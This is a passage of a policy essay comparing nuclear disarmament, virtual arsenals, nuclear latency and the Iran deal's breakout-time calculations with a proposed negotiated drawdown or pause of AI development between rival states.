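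Charles Glaser, a political scientist who has argued against abolition since the 1990s, offers the best reply. In *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998), he pointed out that if great powers got on well enough to disarm safely, their remaining weapons would pose little danger, so removing them would gain little. If relations then soured, the disarmed world would be worse, because a little cheating could give one side a large advantage and everyone would have reason to race to rearm. He returned to the second problem in *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* (2008), one of the few works Schelling credited with openly questioning the goal of disarmament.

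Glaser's argument does not settle the matter, because nuclear arsenals carry a risk of accidents and mistakes even between friendly states. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, but Reppy and Kelleher note that some analysts credit luck as much as deterrence. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1% a year, it is about 40% over fifty years, and a good deal of nervousness is worth accepting to remove that risk, but someone who puts the annual chance at 0.01% should probably side with Glaser.

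The record supports Schelling's doubt that good relations last. Reppy and Kelleher began their project on a stable transition to low numbers of nuclear weapons in 2014. By 2017, after Russia had annexed Crimea and North Korea had tested more bombs, they thought conditions for disarmament had worsened, and wrote that any plan would have to withstand such shocks. An agreement that is safe only while its members trust one another gives them little protection against what they fear.

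Other supporters of disarmament have treated rearmament as a problem to solve in advance. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), George Perkovich and James Acton discussed verification, enforcement and hedging as issues that states would have to settle on the way to zero. Schelling referred readers to essays by Scott Sagan and Sverre Lodgaard, in the same issue as his own, for expert analysis of stability without nuclear weapons. Some theorists have gone further and suggested that former nuclear powers should deliberately keep a virtual arsenal.

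### Do a few chips suffice?

Several of Schelling's premises apply to AI at least as well as to bombs. A state that has drawn down its national AI will still have a schedule for rebuilding it, and its stored weights are easier to hide than plutonium because they emit no radiation. Governments would also have more excuses for keeping chips as a hedge, whereas a disarmed country has no innocent reason to keep a bomb's worth of fissile metal in a well.

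Inspection would probably be harder too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what AI treaties could learn from nuclear ones, lists protecting sensitive information and checking nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the problems they are likely to share. It also judges that states are less willing to pay for verification of AI, at least while they see it as a minor security issue. In War on the Rocks, an analyst of AI verification warns that every extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information. This is a serious problem for a Wiesner curve for AI, because an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them, whereas seeing a warhead does not give an inspector one. States may therefore refuse the deep inspection that deep cuts require.

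The premise that a few units suffice does not carry over so easily from bombs to AI chips. Each bomb can destroy a city by itself, but a single chip can do almost nothing. The usefulness of a hidden stock of chips depends on how much computing the dangerous project needs, which is the same even if the rival has no chips.

Suppose training a decisive system takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for a year, and a country has secretly kept 10,000. It has no hope of finishing first against a rival with a million chips. If the rival has none, the cheat's relative advantage is infinite, but training still takes ten years. A rival that notices within two or three years can buy chips, build data centres and overtake it. By contrast, a country that hides ten nuclear bombs from a rival with none has a nuclear monopoly immediately.

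But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, while better methods keep reducing the computing that AI needs. If that requirement halved every year, a cheat who started a little over three years later could finish in a year with the same 10,000 chips. If the cheat has a stored copy of a dangerous model, a few thousand chips might be enough immediately, depending on how many copies the chips can run and what those copies can do. So small numbers of chips are much more dangerous if the drawdown comes after the first dangerous model than before it.

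Wiesner's remedy also works less well for AI. He would have let each side keep enough weapons that a hidden stock could not matter. The equivalent would be to set the limit well above the number of chips that inspectors might miss. If they could miss 10,000 and negotiators want to keep the cheat's advantage to 10%, each side would keep 100,000. But a missile in a silo protects its owner because it can survive an attack and retaliate, and keeping it does not bring either side closer to a first strike. Permitted chips protect a country only by letting it race, and they shorten both sides' breakout times. A higher limit would therefore make cheating less useful but let either side break out faster.

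The incentive to strike first would partly carry over to an AI drawdown. Large data centres are conspicuous and fragile, and a government that saw its rival refilling them in a crisis might bomb or sabotage them before they were ready. But in Schelling's disarmed world, the first country to rearm could threaten a rival that had no means of nuclear retaliation. An AI drawdown would leave both powers' nuclear forces in place, which should make coercion much harder, unless the leading power's AI could find its rival's submarines or stop its missiles.

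## Virtual nuclear arsenals

Schelling expected former nuclear powers to race to rearm in any serious crisis, and thought this made abolition dangerous. Other writers see this ability to rearm as a safeguard, because rivals could soon match a state that cheated. They want states to deliberately keep virtual arsenals, under agreed rules, and to rely on them instead of finished weapons.

### From Schell to Ford

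The consultants of 1946 reasoned in a similar way when they proposed to spread the Authority's plants among countries. Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Abolition* (1984). He thought disarmament had stalled because earlier plans needed a world government to enforce them, as Ford recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010). Schell proposed to rely on deterrence instead. His treaty would abolish the weapons but let countries stay ready to make them, up to a defined limit, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb, so a country that broke the ban would provoke the countries it threatened into building bombs too.

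This works only if the first country to rearm cannot destroy everyone else's factories, so Schell insisted that the capacity to rebuild must survive an attack. He also wanted countries to have large, well-tested defences, which might stop the small and untested force that a cheat could build in secret. But a cheat could have defences too, and these might stop the few weapons its rivals managed to rebuild.

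Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst, developed the idea in articles from 1995 and in a volume of essays he edited in 1997. In his version, the existing nuclear powers would take the warheads off their missiles and partly dismantle their weapons, but keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material. Each could then threaten to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Mazarr thought states could accept this without first transforming their relations, though he admitted the concept was too undeveloped to make a final case for it.

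Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, calls the general idea "countervailing reconstitution" and distinguishes two tiers of capability. A country has Tier One capability if its government deliberately maintains the means to rearm quickly. Tier Two capability is incidental, since any country with an advanced nuclear industry could eventually build a bomb, whether or not its government wants that option. Ford cites a 1990s estimate that perhaps forty countries had Tier Two capability. It will exist in any disarmed world, so the choice is whether former nuclear powers should also maintain Tier One capability.

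The United States already relies on a partial version of a virtual arsenal. From 1994 it kept spare warheads as a hedge in case relations with Russia worsened, and the Bush and Obama administrations planned to replace some of the spares with factories that could make new ones. In 2007, Ford suggested on the government's behalf that this ability to make new warheads might also have to help deter breakout from a world without nuclear weapons.

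### What a state would have to keep

To rebuild an arsenal, a country would need stored plutonium and uranium, warhead components, assembly plants, laboratories, and people trained to use them. It would also need aircraft or missiles to carry the warheads, and communications that let its leaders control the weapons. Aircraft would be the easiest of these to keep, since air forces use them anyway.

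How fast the country could rebuild would depend mostly on how much of this it kept ready. In 1993, James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, said that India and Pakistan could assemble weapons so quickly that it hardly mattered whether they already had. A RAND study of the same year described hypothetical great powers that could rebuild hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and no weapons programme, could have made a crude device within a year, according to a 1999 US intelligence estimate quoted in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's 2024 book. Other estimates for Japan range from under six months to two years.

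American factories could not have met Mazarr's schedule of several dozen weapons within a month by starting from raw materials. In 2010, the government planned for Los Alamos to make at most 80 pits (the plutonium cores of warheads) a year, or six or seven a month. Meeting the schedule would therefore require finished pits in storage. A country that has those has already done much of the work of building a bomb, so shortening the schedule makes a virtual arsenal more like a real one.

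Slower versions have the opposite problem, because people forget how to make things. When the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989, the United States lost the ability to make pits. Los Alamos delivered its first replacement in 2003, and no pit passed the government's quality review until 2007. Part of the delay was because nobody was in a hurry at first. But Los Alamos also cast its pits, whereas Rocky Flats had shaped them by working the metal, and the cast pits behaved slightly differently.

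The United States also forgot how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in the W-76 warhead. Officials had kept few records of the process, and by the time they needed more of the material, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The country did not manage to make it again until 2008. Scientists later worked out that the original process had accidentally added an impurity that the material needed, and that the cleaner modern process had left it out.

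This happened in a country that still had thousands of nuclear weapons and spent heavily on maintaining them. A disarmed country might not discover that it could no longer rebuild its weapons until it tried. Countries would also lose their expertise at different speeds, so a negotiated balance could shift without anyone noticing. A government can reduce the risk by choosing simpler weapons, as France did when it tested an easier-to-make version of its main warhead in the 1990s. It can also keep its staff in practice, as Russia does by continually taking apart and remaking a share of its warheads.

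The state would then have to protect everything it needs to rebuild its arsenal. An enemy might be able to stop it from rebuilding by successfully attacking just the warhead store, the assembly plant, the port or the control system. Disarming a submarine on patrol is harder because the enemy has to find and destroy the submarine or its missiles. Weapons experts told Ford that a simple conventional attack on the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and takes apart American warheads, would immediately cripple the whole American system.

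Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two physicists who support disarmament, think a state could protect its facilities for rebuilding weapons from attack by burying them and spreading them out. Ford doubts that a state could bury a whole working system. As with small arsenals, inspection could also help an attacker. Mazarr conceded that there is a fairly direct trade-off between verifying the facilities and ensuring that they survive an attack, and that it might be unavoidable.

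### Can a factory deter?

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz rejected virtual arsenals in an essay for Mazarr's volume. He thought that only finished weapons could deter. Many people had doubted that the United States would use even its thousands of existing weapons to defend its allies, and Waltz thought they would not believe a promise to build weapons first and then use them. He also thought an aggressor could seize a city such as Hamburg before its victim rearmed, then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to get the city back.

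Iraq's experience in 1990 and 1991 supports him. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* recounts that Saddam Hussein began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991. Although American commanders worried about an Iraqi bomb, the American-led coalition began its ground offensive on 24 February and had liberated Kuwait four days later.

Fuhrmann answers that nuclear weapons are a last resort even for countries that have them. American combat troops had been in Vietnam for about four years before Richard Nixon put nuclear forces on alert in 1969. A country that enters a long war without a bomb may therefore have time to make one, and an attacker has to take this into account. This seems right for two large countries that could each fight for months, but it offers little to a small country that could lose in three weeks.

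Waltz also feared that the temptation to strike first, which secure arsenals had removed, would return. Ford took this objection seriously and found the replies weak. Mazarr argued that states were very unlikely to adopt a policy of firing weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford answered that a state's declared policy would do little to reassure an enemy that could still lose its factories. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that the first weapons back on alert would stabilize the rest of the race. Ford replied that if alert weapons are so stabilizing, it is hard to see why anyone should dismantle them.

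In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) observes that the argument for virtual arsenals relies on self-help, the principle that each state must protect itself, which critics normally use to argue against disarmament. Acton asks under what conditions states would have little incentive to rearm merely because they feared that an adversary might. This is harder to achieve than deterring a deliberate cheat, because two governments that both want to keep the ban could still rearm if each thinks it would be too dangerous to rebuild second.

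Differences in rebuilding speed make that fear more reasonable. In a 2010 paper with Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin, Acton noted that Russia could probably make far more pits a year than the United States, because it never stopped remaking its warheads. Negotiators could try to equalize rebuilding times, but they would have to compare secret weapon designs and military procedures, then keep the times equal as technology changed. Ford could not see how anyone would do this.

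A virtual arsenal also does little to deter a government that does not want a nuclear monopoly, because the threat is that rivals will rearm and end the cheat's monopoly. A country that fears a neighbour's much stronger army might prefer a world in which everyone has rearmed, since its own bombs would then protect it from invasion.

Ford thinks virtual arsenals already help governments give up spare warheads, and that they may be the least bad option if nuclear technology keeps spreading. But he suspects that great powers would agree to rely on virtual arsenals alone only after their rivalry had faded, when they would need such arsenals less.

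### A race between thirty days and forty

Suppose that one state needs 30 days to rebuild its first weapon and its rival needs 40, and that the faster state can then finish another every two days. In the condition for a timely answer, *d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w*, the breakout time *b* is 30 days if the faster state cheats, and the answer time *a* is 40. The condition becomes

*d* + 10 ≤ *w*,

so the slower state is safe only if the faster one needs a lead of at least ten days plus however long the breakout went unnoticed. If the slower state cheats, it gets no lead at all unless it hides its work for more than ten days.

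In the first case, the slower state's facilities are vulnerable because it has a single assembly plant, in a known place, that a nuclear weapon would destroy. The faster state has its first bomb on day 30 and can end the race that day. The lead it needs, *w*, is zero, so the slower state loses even if it notices the breakout at once.

The slower state can lengthen *w* by building spare plants. If it has six, the faster state needs six bombs and finishes the last on day 40, just as the slower state completes its own first weapon. If the slower state takes ten days to notice the breakout, it needs eleven plants. Each plant must also have its own stores and staff, because the faster state could stop them all by destroying a shared stock of pits.

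If ordinary bombs can also destroy the plants, the rebuilding times hardly matter, because either state could strike on the first day.

Suppose the slower state has put its plants, stores and missiles in tunnels that the faster state's first dozen bombs cannot destroy. The faster state still has a monopoly for ten days, from day 30 until the slower state finishes its own bombs, but it can no longer prolong it. If it attacks or threatens the slower state in that time, it does so knowing that the slower state will soon have bombs too. The ten-day lead therefore matters only if the faster state can use it to gain something that it can keep afterward.

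A state that rearmed first probably could not conquer a large country. Germany and the Soviet Union took a little over a month to overrun Poland in 1939. But it could seize a border region and leave its rival to decide whether retaking the region was worth a nuclear war. It could also threaten to destroy a city a day until its rival surrendered. Tunnels would not protect the cities, and some governments might not hold out for ten days.

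Once the facilities are safe, slow detection may do more harm than slow assembly. If the slower state takes three weeks to notice, the monopoly lasts 31 days, almost as long as Germany's 1939 campaign in Poland. Better inspection that cut detection to one week would shorten the monopoly by 14 days, while giving both states equal rebuilding times would shorten it by only ten. Detection also depends on politics. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, noted in Mazarr's volume that Allied inspectors had ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and argued that officials avoid finding violations when the consequences would be unwelcome.

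In a real crisis, neither government would know that the gap was ten days. Given what happened with Fogbank, a careful planner in the slower state would have to allow for a gap of a hundred days, and might recommend starting to rebuild at the first sign of trouble. The faster state's planners would have to allow for that early start.

A ten-day delay could matter more in a race to rebuild AI than in a race to rebuild nuclear weapons, even if the facilities were safe. The slower nuclear state has effectively caught up once it has a few bombs that can survive an attack. If a state restores its AI ten days late, however, its rival may have used the time to improve its own AI and widen the gap. Tunnels would also help less, because although a state could bury stored chips, the nearest equivalent of Mazarr's dismantled weapons, chips in use need a large power supply that an enemy could attack.

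### Does the ability to build a bomb deter?

No two rivals have faced each other with only virtual arsenals. The closest evidence comes from countries with nuclear latency, which Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* defines as having many or all of the capabilities needed to develop nuclear weapons without having fully built them.

Some governments believe that latency helps them. Before North Korea's first nuclear test, its officials showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had now seen the country's deterrent. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) tells this story and cites a secret 1978 Brazilian document that described the ability to make weapons as a source of bargaining power.

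To test such beliefs, Fuhrmann and his collaborators identified about 250 plants in 33 countries that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the hardest step in making a bomb. He then studied pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010, using the similarity of their votes at the United Nations to measure how their relations changed after one of them acquired such a plant. He compared this change with the change over the same period in similar pairs where neither state had acquired a plant, a method called difference-in-differences.

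The results depended on how the state seemed to be using its plant. If it was keeping its options open without racing for a bomb, the rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12% more similar, and this lasted at least six years. If it was racing, they became 10 to 32% less similar. In other tests, Fuhrmann found that states that held back had fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. States that were racing deterred conflict much less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

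Votes at the United Nations measure deterrence only indirectly, since a government can vote with its neighbour and still invade it. *Reaping Rewards*, another chapter of the book (2024), tests deterrence more directly by examining crises and fatal military disputes. The distinction between restraint and racing is also a problem, because Fuhrmann classified states by what they were doing, but deterrence depends on what their rivals believed, and officials in the same government often disagree about that. For this reason, he treats the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

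Mehta and Whitlark's earlier study, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), also counted a state as latent if it had enrichment or reprocessing plants. It compared a range of military and bargaining outcomes and reached a gloomier conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

Fuhrmann's distinction might explain part of the disagreement. If two thirds of latent states are restrained and see relations improve by 10%, while the other third are racing and see them worsen by 20%, a study that pooled them would find an average effect of zero, even though most of the states benefited. But the two studies also differ in their methods and in much of what they measured, so the disagreement may have other causes.

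Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark's *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022) argues that latency leaves other governments uncertain about a state's intentions. Ford's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024) accepts that countries on the brink of a bomb seem to gain some deterrent power, but calls the concept slippery. Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) argues that latent deterrence is most likely to succeed when a state can make fissile material, can convince others that it is not bent on arming, and faces stakes high enough to make its threat believable. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are especially well placed to meet these conditions. All three are American allies, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from latency and how much from American protection.

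Fuhrmann sees some reason to think latent powers could still practise nuclear deterrence after general disarmament. He adds that a state would probably have to be within days of a bomb to deter a quick invasion. Mazarr's virtual arsenals could meet that standard, but they would make it hard to reassure other states. Japan's neighbours can believe that its nuclear plants exist to make electricity, but a former nuclear power that stores warhead parts and drills its staff in assembling them could not offer a similar civilian explanation.

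Two powers that had drawn down their AI would keep a partly civilian capacity to rebuild it. Their chips and engineers would have plenty of civilian uses, but a team that regularly practised restarting the old national model would not. Inspectors could attend drills scheduled in advance, but a drill held during a crisis would still look like the start of a breakout.

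## Iran's nuclear programme and the measurement of breakout time

In 2015, Iran had no nuclear weapons and denied wanting any, but it had thousands of centrifuges that could enrich uranium for them. That year, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to cut back its programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to be at least twelve months. The deal remains the most careful attempt to build an agreement around breakout time, though it limited only Iran, whereas an AI drawdown between rivals would limit both sides.

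### How much work a bomb takes

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Iran turns uranium into a gas and feeds it into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine changes the mixture very little, so engineers pipe many together.

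Engineers measure this sorting in separative work units. The number of units depends on the share of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. Most of the sorting comes early. If no uranium-235 ended up in the waste, a plant starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium would have to remove about 809 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67% uranium-235. It would have to remove 988 to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%, the usual grade for weapons.

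The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s, its oldest and weakest type of centrifuge. Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, put the work for one bomb at about 5,000 units starting from natural uranium, and an IR-1's output at 0.75 to 1 unit a year. Heinonen used to run the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If each machine produces 0.9 units, the calculation is

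5,060 × 0.9 ≈ 4,550 units a year

5,000 ÷ 4,550 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months.

Estimated breakout time depends on the inputs. It is 16 months if each centrifuge performs 0.75 separative work units a year, and 12 months if each performs 1. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also estimates 12 months, but from 4,000 units of work and 0.79 units per machine. It assumes a bomb with 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and notes that some experts think a moderately skilled designer could manage with 7 kg. By the same arithmetic, enriching that amount would take about five months.

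### Why the deal also capped the stockpile

All these figures are for enrichment starting from natural uranium, but in November 2015 Iran had about 8.3 tonnes of uranium gas already enriched to around 3.5%. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* uses a spreadsheet by the hydrogen bomb designer Richard Garwin to give the enrichment work needed per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from three starting points. The table multiplies those figures by 27.8 kg, the amount of weapons-grade uranium that contains the 25 kg of uranium-235 the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The last row applies the same formula to uranium at 60%.

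| Starting material | Work per kg of 90% uranium | Work per bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 170 units | 4,730 units | 12.5 months |
| 3.67% | 63 units | 1,760 units | 4.6 months |
| 19.75% | 18 units | 490 units | 1.3 months |
| 60% | 4.4 units | 120 units | 10 days |

Before the deal, Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1s and had plenty of low-enriched uranium gas. The same method gives a breakout time of 2.6 months, consistent with the two to three months estimated in the Washington Institute's *Technical Implications of Trump's JCPOA Announcement*. Cutting the number of centrifuges to 5,060 would alone have raised the breakout time only to 4.6 months.

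So the deal also capped the stock at 300 kg of gas. That gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, enough for roughly a quarter of a bomb, and starting with it would save Iran about 800 units of work. With both limits, breakout time is a little over ten months. With the cap alone and all 9,000 machines running, it would have been about six months, so the deal needed both limits.

### What the year did not count

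The twelve-month figure covered only the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, and build the rest of the weapon, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* estimated at several months or more. It also described Iran as very unlikely to break out for a single untested bomb. For both reasons, the twelve-month figure understated how long Iran would have needed.

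The one-year breakout time, however, applied only to plants that inspectors knew about. US intelligence thought that if Iran tried to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities. A hidden plant as large as the permitted one would have halved the time. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), written before the final terms, complained that American negotiators did not seem to be demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out a large stock of undeclared centrifuges. The final deal partly addressed this by giving inspectors access to undeclared sites and letting them monitor the wider centrifuge programme.

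Heinonen pointed out that breakout time is useful only as the sum of the time to detect a violation and the time to act on it. This is the condition *d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w* without *w*. If Iran cheated openly, he thought inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid its work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months and a second round another month, leaving other governments three or four months to respond. Iran could also dispute what counted as a breach, or exceed the limits so gradually that no single step seemed worth a crisis.

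He also warned that better machines could shrink the margin. If Iran had managed to run a new centrifuge ten times as productive as the IR-1, about 500 of them would have matched its entire permitted plant. The deal therefore restricted research and the use of advanced centrifuges, as well as counting the machines in service. Verifying all this was cheap. The IAEA (2025) put the cost at €10.4 million a year, including the wider inspection powers.

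### From a year to a few days

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran kept to its limits. Iran still had its engineers and had stored its surplus centrifuges, and in 2019 it began to exceed the limits one at a time. In February 2021 it stopped letting inspectors into the workshops that made centrifuges, and later that year it began enriching uranium to 60%. By September 2022 its plants could do about 16,600 units of enrichment work a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022). That was nearly four times the capacity the deal allowed.

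At that rate, Iran could in theory have turned 60% uranium into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about three days, though rearranging the centrifuges would have taken longer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg at 60% by 13 June 2025. This was enough for about ten bombs, with some 97% of the enrichment work already done. No other state that has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to this level.

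On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. On 22 June the United States hit the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

### What the strikes destroyed and what survived

The bombing did the most damage to buildings and machines. It destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, and hit four uranium-processing plants at Isfahan. Later that year, Iranian officials said the country had stopped enriching because of the damage.

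The uranium probably survived. The IAEA believes that about half of the uranium enriched to 60% was in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of the programme, thinks most of the material is too deep for American bombs to reach.

Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it still has, because four years before the strikes the IAEA lost the ability to monitor the workshops that make them. If Iran still has its uranium enriched to 60%, it would need only about 370 of its better centrifuges to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb a month. Each of these machines produces three to five separative work units a year.

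Israel also killed several leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, thinks their deaths made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said. The loss of know-how is probably harder to measure than the other losses.

Before the June strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to make a bomb, and afterwards nine months to a year, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026. These estimates include the time to build the weapon, so they are not directly comparable with the deal's twelve-month breakout time. Two months into a second American and Israeli campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, the estimate had not changed. American forces had mostly attacked conventional targets, and few nuclear targets remained that they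 could readily hit.

Some officials think the setback was larger. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argues that Iran can no longer defend its nuclear sites if it tries to rush to a bomb. But by June 2026, Western officials rated the risk of a secret Iranian bomb programme higher than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War* (2026). Both views could be right, because Iran may want a bomb more even if it would now take longer to build one.

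The strikes lengthened Iran's breakout time by roughly six months, but they weakened detection much more. Before the war, the IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, and by late November 2026 inspectors had not seen the uranium for seventeen months, longer than the nine months to a year that US intelligence thought Iran needed to build a bomb. Spies and satellites might well have noticed an attempt to build one, but the inspectors could no longer rule it out.

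Both sides have reasons for the deadlock. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The agency still did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An inspection could reassure Iran's enemies, but it could also help them choose targets. Stalin had the same worry about inspections in 1946.

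Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by November, but the two sides had not settled the war. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, said Iran would not send "a single atom" of its enriched uranium abroad. On 21 November, El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026) reported that the foreign minister was open to a deal that left the material in the country. The same day, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over that stockpile.

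### Did the capability deter attack or invite it?

Iran's ability to build a bomb did not prevent two wars within nine months. A country with nuclear latency implicitly threatens to build a bomb if attacked, but Israel and the United States evidently thought they could destroy enough of Iran's capacity to build one first. Schell insisted that the capacity to rebuild must survive an attack, and most of Iran's did not, even though its enrichment plant at Fordow lay deep inside a mountain. The uranium stored in the tunnels survived better, which supports Ford's doubt that a state can bury a whole working system.

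Fuhrmann's distinction between states that hold back from building a bomb and states that race for one helps explain why the threat failed. US intelligence and the IAEA both concluded that Iran stopped its warhead effort in 2003, so by that measure it was holding back. But uranium enriched to 60% has very little civilian use, so rivals had reason to think Iran was racing. Its latent capability was enough to alarm them but too small to deter them.

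Still, the record does not show that latency always invites attack. Iran had uranium enriched to 60% for about four years before anyone launched a large-scale attack on its nuclear plants, and its latency may have deterred an unknown number of attacks in that time. The surviving stockpile did not protect Iran from bombing, but it gives Iran something to bargain with, because the United States cannot easily eliminate it without either a deal or a dangerous ground raid on the tunnels.

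The sequence of events makes it doubtful that Iran's short breakout time caused the crisis. Trump left the deal in 2018 even though the breakout time was long, at about a year. When the second war started in 2026, US intelligence thought Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb, about twice as far away as before the first war. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists other American aims, including the destruction of Iran's ballistic missiles.

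A government that thinks its enemy is a few days from a bomb may feel it has to act on a suspicion, whereas with a year's warning it could wait for a second round of samples. The short breakout time of 2025 probably made the first war more likely without being its main cause. The second war is better evidence of what happens when inspectors cannot verify what a country is doing. The United States and Iran held talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the attack came two days after the second date. At the time, the IAEA could not confirm whether Iran had stopped enriching or where its uranium was.

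### A breakout time for AI

A proposal published shortly before the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 would model a pause in AI development on the Iran deal. It would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one, whereas most plans for a pause limit chips, the size of training runs or what models may do. The proposal defines AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons.

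The argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose a team needs a year to get from 60% of the way to a dangerous model to 80%, and then, using the better AI it has built, six months for the last 20%. A pause at 60% gives rivals 18 months to react, while a pause at 80% gives them only six. A harmless model can therefore still be too close to a dangerous one to permit.

The two or three years include a large margin for error, with the aim that the true figure is at least one year. The reasoning in the proposal is that aiming for three years and getting one is much better than aiming for one and getting four months. Negotiators could meet the target with different combinations of limits, such as a stronger permitted model but fewer chips. They could also change the limits later. For example, if somebody published a much better training method, the treaty body might order the deletion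 of the strongest permitted model.

AI would be easier to control than uranium in one respect. Several countries can supply the special steel and carbon fibre used in centrifuges, but only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Controlling these machines would help limit future chips but would not affect the millions that already exist, and a chip, unlike a bomb, can be used to make further advances.

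By the proposal's own estimates, two to three years would be hard to achieve. It puts self-improving AI one to two years away at the present pace, and suggests deleting some of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6, to delay everyone. But models whose weights anyone can download are only six to eight months behind, so deletion could add at most about that much, for a total of roughly one and a half to two and a half years. A covert team with fewer chips would need longer than the whole industry, so the target might still be reachable, but that would depend mainly on the limits on chips.

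The proposal treats uranium as the simpler case because each kilogram takes the same amount of work and having some does not speed up the rest. Enrichment levels, however, are misleading. Uranium at 60% looks two-thirds of the way to 90%, but the table of separative work shows that 97% of the work is already done. Test scores could mislead in the same way if a treaty used them to limit AI, because a model that still fails at dangerous tasks might need only a little more work to succeed.

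To repeat the 2015 calculation for AI, negotiators would need a counterpart to each of its inputs. The IAEA's 25 kg is a rough convention, but it reflects the physics of a chain reaction, and nobody has an equivalent figure for dangerous AI. The counterpart to a centrifuge's output is the useful work of a chip, which depends on training methods that keep improving. Researchers have tried to calculate this in a model of hidden chips. The counterpart to the 300 kg of gas is the AI models and data a state already has. Inspectors can weigh gas, but they cannot be sure they have found every copy of an AI model.

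Inspectors might test their estimate of breakout time by timing a supervised team as it tries to get from the permitted level towards the dangerous one. This would provide the most direct evidence available, but it would require the research that the treaty forbids. Both powers would have to trust the team with the results, and a successful trial would show everyone how to break out faster.

The proposal attributes the end of the Iran deal to politics rather than to its design, and treats China as an easier partner for the United States than Iran was. The first claim is mostly fair, since Iran was keeping to the limits when Trump withdrew. The second is doubtful because Iran was much weaker than the countries it bargained with, which could threaten it with sanctions or air strikes. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so the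 time *a* each needs to answer a breakout could be much longer, and the breakout time would have to be longer to match.

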